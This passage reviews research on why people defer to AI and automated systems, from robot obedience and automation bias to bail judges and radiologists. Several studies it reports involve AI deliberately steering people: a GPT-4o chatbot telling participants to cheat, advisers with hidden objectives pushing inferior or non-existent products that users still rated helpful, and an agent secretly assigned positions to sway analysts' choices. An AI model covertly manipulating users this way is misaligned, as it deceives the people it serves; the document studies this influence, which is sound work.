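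A later series of experiments supports this reading. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) varied the robot's body and also tried a remote-controlled robot. About half the participants kept working after saying they wanted to stop, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed. They suggest that whether people see the robot as having authority matters more. This fits the argument of Yasseri and colleagues that an AI system gets its authority from the position an organisation gives it.

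A position of authority can also put people off. In a University of Toronto study described in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, 32 people met a robot that was either running the experiment or assisting a human who ran it. They were more likely to trust its help when it was the assistant. People can decline help, so they may be more likely to obey orders from a robot in charge but pay less attention to its advice. People have also followed a robot during a staged fire, though urgency may have been part of the reason. The robots in Manitoba gave people direct orders, so those experiments tested obedience and don't show what people would do for a robot that had asked for nothing.

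### What people say about obeying AI

Psychologists have tried to measure how inclined different people are to obey AI. *When Humans Obey AI* reports six studies with 972 participants, which produced a ten-item questionnaire called the Obedience to AI Scale. Its two parts cover whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to it. Answers to the different items were closely related, and the researchers also tested whether scores stayed stable over a week.

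High scorers were less open and less agreeable, thought less critically when using AI, and were more inclined to see human qualities in it. They also scored higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers propose that some people obey AI out of submission and conformity, and others out of dominance and a wish to exploit. Dominant people may obey because an instruction excuses something selfish they already wanted to do.

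In the sixth study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told people to cheat in a dice game. People who scored higher on the scale behaved more dishonestly. This makes the scale more credible, but manipulative people may cheat more no matter who suggests it. To attribute the dishonesty to the AI's authority, one would need to know how the same people behave when a human gives the instruction and when nobody does.

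Another questionnaire covered epistemic authority, which means being accepted as a source on what is true and therefore on what it is better to do. For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), researchers in Milan surveyed 610 people, starting with computer science students and letting the survey spread from there. Over 60 per cent of them were under 26. Respondents said whether they would prefer an AI or humans to judge a criminal case, interview them for a job or assess their credit, and whether they would choose a navigation system's route or a friend's.

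People who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI, but the links were weak. The strongest correlation, 0.26, was with willingness to see AI replace experts, so the two measures share only about 7 per cent of their variation. The correlation with willingness to follow the navigation system was 0.16. Respondents who cared more about respect for authority were slightly less inclined to let AI judge a criminal case (a correlation of −0.11). One might expect the opposite if people regarded AI as an authority like a judge or a parent. The correlation is too small to be strong evidence, and the researchers collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when most people had little experience of chatbots.

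People face no consequences for saying in a questionnaire that they would or wouldn't follow an AI. A scenario also leaves out the supervisor and the rest of the caseload, and it doesn't record what the person would have decided alone. People's conduct can also differ from their opinions. Weggemans, who wrote a book on blind trust in technology, would presumably have scored low on any questionnaire about obeying machines. Yet in Leiden University's *GPS blunders and security risks* (2025), he recalls that on the day he submitted the book, he trusted a weather app that forecast no rain despite a very cloudy sky, went out to celebrate without a coat and got soaked.

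### Staff who followed a watch list

Much of Weggemans's thesis concerns security work. He describes mistakes involving the US government's terrorist watch list, which airlines and officials use to screen passengers. One airline pilot could not board his own plane because his name was on the list, although he was certified to carry a gun in the cockpit. Airline employees refused to let federal air marshals onto flights they were supposed to protect because their names resembled those of suspects. In Florida, an 18-month-old girl had to leave a plane after the system flagged her. Weggemans reports that some security staff admitted acting against their own ideas in such cases.

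Weggemans explains this with the psychological idea of a script, a learned sequence of behaviour for a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, people know without thinking to find a table and look at the menu. People also learn scripts for dealing with authority, which are triggered by cues such as a uniform or a title. A computer can provide similar cues if it does the work of a customs officer or has a name like Socrates, a system that calculates social benefits. In a 1996 experiment that Weggemans cites, people rated news clips more highly when they watched them on a television labelled as a news set, though it was identical to the one beside it. However, rating a news clip is very different from taking a toddler off a plane, so the result may not apply to decisions that serious.

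The watch-list cases are limited evidence because they can't show how often staff defer. The thesis is a work of philosophy, and Weggemans took the cases from press and court reports rather than from observing or interviewing staff. Newspapers report when staff remove a toddler, but not when they sensibly let one through.

Staff also had ordinary reasons to comply. "No fly" on a screen is close to an order, an airline employee can do little to check whether the passenger is the suspect, and letting a real terrorist board would be a catastrophic mistake. Some staff admitted that they disagreed, which suggests that the computer had not simply persuaded them, but they may still have feared a penalty or just been obeying their employer.

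Weggemans also gives the example of Kentucky bail judges, over whom the computer had little authority. According to research by Megan Stevenson that he cites, 90 per cent of defendants would have gone free without money bail if the judges had always followed the risk assessment, but fewer than a third of defendants did. Albright's finding that the recommendation made judges more lenient is compatible with this, since advice can change many decisions even if judges reject it most of the time. Weggemans suggests that judges resisted partly because of their institutional authority, and surveys have found that judges tend to think their judgement is more accurate than a risk tool's.

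### Whether rank changes deference

A 2026 survey suggests that executives defer to AI more than their staff do, which counts against the idea that high standing protects people from deferring to a machine. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers in August. All of them worked at companies with at least 100 employees and said they used AI at work.

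| Rank | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |

With groups of this size, the gap between individual contributors and everyone above them is unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point difference between managers and executives could easily be. The gap therefore seems to depend on whether people manage others rather than on whether they run the company.

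Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly. He adds that AI is good at summaries and less good at the specific problems individual contributors face. If he is right, the cause may be how closely people know the work, since somebody who handles the details can more easily notice when the AI gets them wrong. The survey also left out people who don't use AI, who may make up a different share of each rank.

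Peck points out that the survey measured how much people said they trusted AI, not whether they followed its advice on important decisions. Trust also differs from obedience, since an executive may think AI has better judgement than she does without feeling that it has any right to tell her what to do.

The survey may be more relevant to the people below her. The caseworker followed the score because she guessed that her managers would want her to. If about a third of managers who use AI trust it over their own judgement, her guess is plausible, although such a manager may still want staff to question it.

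## The view that people are persuaded or save effort

The caseworker could sign for an investigation without fearing anyone or believing that the score has authority over her. Perhaps the 16 persuades her that the father's old convictions matter more than she thought, since the software draws on thousands of families and she has met a few hundred. Or perhaps it is late on a Friday, she has eleven reports still open, and she relies on the score to save herself an hour of reading.

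These explanations are more ordinary than fear or obedience, and they probably account for much of what people do with software. If she finds the score convincing, she comes to believe the child may be in danger. If she is saving effort, she may never form a view of her own, and would then have no private disagreement to suppress when she signs.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias occurs when people save effort by relying on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so adopt its mistakes. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s from work on aircraft cockpits, where pilots had come to depend on automatic warnings. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. It can also cause errors of omission,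 in which people miss something the system did not flag, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no alarm went off.

Both errors can happen in a child welfare office. The caseworker makes an error of commission if she investigates a family because its score included the convictions of a man who left years ago. She makes an error of omission if she closes a report with a score of 4 and never notices that the neighbour also mentioned bruises. Errors of omission are harder to find in an office's records because the decision matches the score, so there is no override to count.

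Skitka, Mosier and a colleague reported in 2000 that people who had to answer for their accuracy relied on automation less and made fewer errors of commission. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey linked overreliance to trust, since people check a system less as they come to trust it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro connect both findings to today's chatbots in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Recent reviews, such as Raees and Papangelis's, assess whether people rely on AI to the right degree. By that standard, ignoring good advice is also a mistake.

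The finding about accountability is a problem for the view that people follow machines out of fear, because people who dread having to explain themselves should defer more when they are held accountable. But the effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for. A caseworker whose managers judge her on accuracy has a reason to check the score. If she only has to explain departures from the score, she has a reason to accept it.

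Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe how people save effort in practice. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more of the work completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they finished less of the test. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can lose track of whether their work is sound even when they know that someone will grade it.

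### A trial with randomly assigned advice

The most detailed evidence of persuasion comes from a trial that Anthropic published on 27 October 2026. Anthropic makes Claude Code, the AI agent in the trial, and employs two of the three researchers. The third belongs to its fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment.

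The analysts worked for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its members or close it. About 40 per cent of members had enrolled, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but it had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions about method before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

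| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

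Each choice of method could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and decision. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. Nobody told the analysts to follow the agent, and none of them guessed that its opinions had been assigned.

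On the four decisions about method, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had made no difference. Put another way, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it didn't. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts' own preferences can't explain a gap of that size.

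The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its lean raised the chance of a given recommendation by 17 percentage points, which is equivalent to analysts agreeing with it about 58 per cent of the time on a choice between two options. A difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.069). However, the agent may have affected the recommendation indirectly, by influencing earlier decisions such as how analysts measured productivity. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

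Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The analysts who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, though. People asked to justify a method normally give the reasons for it, and may not think to add who first suggested them.

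The trial contains signs of both persuasion and saved effort. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 per cent of decisions, which looks like saving effort. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, so it often had no opinion to overcome. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. That rate was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed, which suggests either that the agent's arguments were convincing or that the analysts gave way.

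The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither more experienced analysts nor those who trusted AI less were reliably more resistant to its influence. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The figure of 86 per cent has several limitations. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An agent without such instructions might push less hard, but it would not be neutral. When the researchers ran it without assigning a side, it settled on the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

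The trial also produced a result favourable to Anthropic's product. Eleven recruits chose to work without AI, and six of their analyses (55 per cent) had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. These recruits also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But the group was small, and because its members had chosen to work without AI, they may have differed from the others to begin with.

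### When neither option is wrong

The analysts did not make a mistake by deferring to the agent. Overreliance means following wrong AI output when one could have known better, so it can only happen when there is a right answer. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both sensible measures of productivity, and an analyst who adopted either at the agent's suggestion did competent work. If she had no strong view to begin with, taking a good suggestion was a reasonable use of her hour.

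Whoever reads the result bears the loss. Suppose the board hires ten analysts and eight recommend extending the service. If they worked independently, the board has learned that the conclusion holds up under different choices of method. But if all ten used the same agent and followed its usual preferences, the board has learned little more than one analyst could have told it. A reviewer who looks for errors won't discover this, because none of the analyses contains one.

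A child welfare office has the same difficulty. Whether a child is in danger is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer at the time, but deciding whether to investigate because a nine-year-old is alone after school is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and how much intrusion a family should have to bear. Two good caseworkers could disagree about that judgement. The office has a human sign the form partly so that somebody makes it, but nobody can tell from the signature whether the signer did.

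Unnoticed influence can also lead people to worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four options in a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best, but some advisers had a hidden objective of promoting a worse one, such as a product that didn't exist or a subscription that was hard to leave. These advisers raised the odds that a participant would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent of those who consulted one type of misaligned adviser called it helpful, as did 78.9 per cent of those who consulted another type that also used established influence tactics. The participants were rating their own preferences and had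 no employer to please, so the shift looks like persuasion.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can usually say so, just as the caseworker could ask for more information before she decides. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

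In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time, participants declined 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent with it.

In the remaining three experiments, which added financial incentives, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They could therefore expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

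| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Optional advice, reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic advice, reminder at every question | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The researchers predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no detectable weakening in any of the three experiments. In the two experiments with constant reminders, money made people with AI a little more willing to decline, but they remained far less willing than people without AI. Money also made participants consult the AI less often when it was optional, and those with AI got more answers right when money was at stake.

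Participants with AI still lost more money than those without it. In the experiment with optional advice and constant reminders, participants who had AI and played for money were right 16 per cent of the time, declined to answer 8 per cent of the time and were wrong the other 76 per cent. Under the payment rule, that costs about 36 cents over six questions. Participants without AI were right 27 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent, which costs about 3 cents.

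The AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. When no money was at stake, people with AI gave more answers than people without it but got only 9.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some of those with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

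Saving effort is not a good explanation for the experiments in which advice was optional. The easiest option was to leave the box blank, which counted as declining, but participants asked the AI. Persuasion fits better, particularly given their confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open. People may trust the AI, having an answer available may make them less reluctant to commit, or fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

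These participants had no easy way to check the colour of a cartoon turtle, and they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, so it would be unfair to call them all gullible. The researchers also put these questions to some stronger models, which were often right on all but the hardest. Someone used to such a chatbot has decent reason to believe it. The experiments can't show how often people would decline to follow the advice if it were usually correct.

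### Cognitive surrender

The evidence that people follow AI to save effort is better when they could easily have checked the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick answer that is wrong. In one example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. They could find the mistake in a few seconds, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

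Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore it. Hidden prompts made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them into an error.

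Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is strategically handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. The caseworker would be offloading if she had the software count the earlier reports about a family and then decided for herself what they meant. She would be surrendering if she adopted the software's assessment of whether the child was safe and thought of it as her own.

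Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It persisted under time pressure, and also when people received both payment and feedback on each question. Payment and feedback may have weakened it, as one would expect if people were partly saving effort.

The name makes the behaviour sound worse than it may be. If the effects in the first experiment held for any mixture of right and wrong answers, a chatbot that was right a fraction r of the time would change people's accuracy by

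25r − 15(1 − r)

percentage points. This is positive whenever r is above 0.375, so people would do better with a chatbot that was wrong more often than right. Shaw himself says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that surrender is not always irrational and that AI can improve judgement in many settings. He also calls the experiments a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of how people use AI, since they relied on structured puzzles. He believes that users often slip into surrender without realising it.

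### Persuaded, or going along

None of these experiments is good evidence of anticipatory compliance. Nobody told people to follow the AI, and groups of people acted differently because of it, although the results don't identify which individuals would have chosen otherwise. But the experiments don't show that people expected anyone to prefer that they follow the AI, or to penalize them if they didn't. An analyst who finds the agent's argument convincing isn't guessing what her superiors want, and neither is someone who never notices the agent's influence.

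Anticipation could still have played some part. Paid volunteers often try to do what researchers seem to want, and the participants who answered film questions may have thought they were supposed to press the button offering AI advice beside every question. Their high confidence suggests that they believed the answers they got, but they reported it to the same researchers, so those reports may also reflect what they thought the researchers wanted.

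Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts "were persuaded or went along", but they did test whether the agent's lean made analysts recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates that the service raises productivity by 1 per cent, well short of the board's threshold, but recommends extending it because the agent favours that. She would seem to be going along, unless the agent had given her some other reason to extend it. The lean raised the chance of such a mismatch by an estimated 23 points, but the result is too uncertain (p = 0.110) to rule out no effect.

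The researchers could learn more by telling analysts about the coin flip and letting them choose again. An analyst who had been persuaded by the argument for measuring yield per hectare could keep her choice, because the argument is just as good if a coin selected it. One who had trusted the agent's judgement would have lost her reason for following it, and one who had gone along against her own view could return to that view. This would not identify analysts who had followed the agent to save effort, since they might keep its choice to avoid redoing the work. A record of which files analysts opened before deciding would be more useful for identifying this group.

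Suppose that, for a random half of reports in the child welfare office, only the caseworker sees the score and her managers can never find out what it was. She will still follow it if she believes it is right or wants to save effort. If she was following it because of what her managers might think, she will go back to her own judgement. If caseworkers followed 90 per cent of the scores that managers could see and 70 per cent of those they couldn't, the 20-point difference would estimate anticipatory compliance, provided the caseworkers believed that managers would never find out the hidden scores.

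## The view that deference is overstated or often justified

Another caseworker with the same report and the same score of 16 might trust her own reading of the file and close it. Some sceptics think she is more typical than the research on automation bias suggests, because people often resist AI advice. Others think that if the software is right more often than the caseworker who opened the investigation, she may have made the better choice, whatever her reasons.

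These claims need separate evidence. They are also in slight tension, because if people often resist good advice, the office should worry that its staff defer too little. Neither claim is about why people defer, since a caseworker who follows the score out of fear may still get the right answer.

### Following advice that fits

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, looked for automation bias in decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed a human expert had.

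A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence, which means following advice when it agrees with what one already believes. They did not find it in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory software. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

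In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people to choose candidates for two jobs with the help of an algorithm whose scores they could edit. About 60 per cent of those with a biased algorithm said they had noticed no bias, yet as a group they changed more scores than people with an unbiased one. Some apparently corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were more likely to miss the bias.

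Dutch police officers behaved similarly with a mock predictive policing system. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who rely on intuition in this way may catch the system's mistakes, but they are unlikely to correct their own mistakes even when the system is fair.

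Participants in all these experiments were free to reject the advice, and their decisions were hypothetical. The results count against the idea that people follow anything a computer produces. But an officer who already agreed with a recommendation does not change his conduct by accepting it, so his agreement is not evidence of compliance.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence of resistance at work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County. After the county introduced its risk score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so call screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether the errors had misled the screeners.

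Screeners overrode 34 per cent of "mandatory screen-in" flags and did not send those reports for investigation, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. When the flag was an error, because the correct score would not have triggered it, they overrode it 43 per cent of the time.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, so the screeners had evidently noticed real differences between the cases.

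The county's guidelines strongly encouraged screeners to investigate flagged reports, so a screener who followed a flag was partly obeying the county. Nobody expected screeners to follow every score on unflagged reports, and they departed from the displayed score most successfully on those reports.

The screeners had two advantages that other workers may lack. They could still see the family's correct history in the county's records, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The score also influenced the experienced staff. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71 per cent, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

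### Teachers who say they distrust AI

A large experiment with Greek teachers is harder for the sceptics to explain. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist labelled each of the answer's five parts correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the proper mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the rest, making the 5 too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a human colleague or an AI grader, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

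When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the proper mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. The raw difference is about 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent.

When the 5 was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

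These teachers clearly did not resist AI more than they resisted people, but the size of the effect gives the sceptics some support. The suggested mark was always 3 points off. When it was too harsh, teachers corrected a little over half of the error if they attributed the mark to a colleague and a little under half if they attributed it to an AI. Most of the error they left in place was unrelated to the AI label.

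Nobody had told the teachers to accept the mark, and they had no obvious reason to fear a penalty, since they were answering a survey in return for a 50-cent donation to charity. Goulas and colleagues think the teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

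Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising result was the contrast between the teachers' opinions and their behavior. They rated AI as less fair and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. Surveys in which professionals say they distrust AI are therefore weak evidence that they resist it.

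### Changes that happen without AI

Researchers can also overstate deference by blaming AI for changes that would have happened anyway. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 software developers on 103 projects before and after they began working with AI coding agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like a clear case of people no longer checking a machine's work.

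But the same changes appeared among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity. Compared with that group, the developers with agents wrote longer descriptions of their proposed changes (an increase of 76.8 per cent) and tested their code slightly more. Awan found no sign that they put less effort into their own work.

The comparison is imperfect because developers on projects without agents may have used chatbots privately, so AI could have contributed to the general decline in careful reviewing. An agent may also have written some of those longer descriptions. Project records don't show whether an employer had told anyone to approve code more quickly. Still, a study without the comparison group would have reported the laxer reviews as an effect of agents.

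### When overriding helps

The argument that deference is justified starts with arithmetic. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a child is in danger, and is right in 92 of 100 cases. A caseworker overrides it in 10 cases, of which only 4 are real errors. She turns 4 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones:

92 + 4 − 6 = 90

The office would have done better without her. In general, if she makes k overrides and c of them are right, she changes the number of correct answers by

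c − (k − c) = 2c − k

This is positive only if c is larger than k ÷ 2, so overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

The caseworker in the example finds errors five times as often as chance would, but she still makes the results worse. If she had overridden 10 cases at random, she would have caught 0.8 errors on average, and accuracy would have fallen to 83.6 per cent. Improving on the AI's results also gets harder as the system improves. If it were right in 97 cases, overriding it 10 times would lower accuracy even if she caught all 3 errors.

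This affects how to interpret the call screeners' success. They overrode 34 per cent of all flags and 43 per cent of the wrong ones. Most of their overrides could have been of wrong flags only if more than about 40 per cent of all flags were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that displayed scores were usually equal or very close to the correct ones, so the screeners probably overrode more correct flags than wrong ones. Those overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because a high risk score is only one reason to investigate a family. But overriding more often when the machine is wrong doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

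Disagreeing with the AI is not reason enough to override it. Suppose the caseworker is right in 80 of 100 cases on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree in about 25 cases. She will be right in about 6 of these and the AI in about 18, so she should defer to it if she knows only that they disagree. But she may have relevant information the software wasn't given, for instance that the father whose convictions raised the score no longer lives with the child. If she overrides only in cases like that, she may well be right more than half the time.

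The rule counts all mistakes as equally bad, which few child welfare offices would accept. Suppose all 10 of her overrides were of low scores, and she found 4 children in danger and investigated 6 families needlessly. If missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, she prevented 36 units of harm and caused 6, even though accuracy fell to 90 per cent. The rule also needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can then replace one wrong answer with another.

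### Bail judges

Bail decisions are well suited to this kind of test because judges have a narrow legal aim, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missing a court date or being rearrested before trial). Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18 per cent of cases, detaining 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

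These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Because the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them, the researchers could estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being lenient.

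At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm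 would improve most of their decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

The judges often overrode the algorithm, but they still responded to it. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the exact score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. More deference does not always produce better results, however. In their separate study of elections, Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election, who had a political reason to defer, followed more of the recommendations to detain, but misconduct changed little.

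### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Nobody told them to follow the AI, which was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. The system was developed in 2019, so the case for following a current one might be stronger.

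Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the gap between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18 per cent. It did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history improved it slightly. The radiologists did better with the AI's help when it predicted with high confidence that the patient did not have a condition, and worse when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. On its own, this would only have reduced how much they gained from the AI. But they also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both were looking at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the AI's agreement may make her more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

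An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologist's judgements would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. Because the radiologists combined the information badly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. They measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. If the specialists were all wrong about a case, a radiologist who read it correctly would have been marked wrong.

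People may give AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so the same people can rely on an AI to save work and still underrate it.

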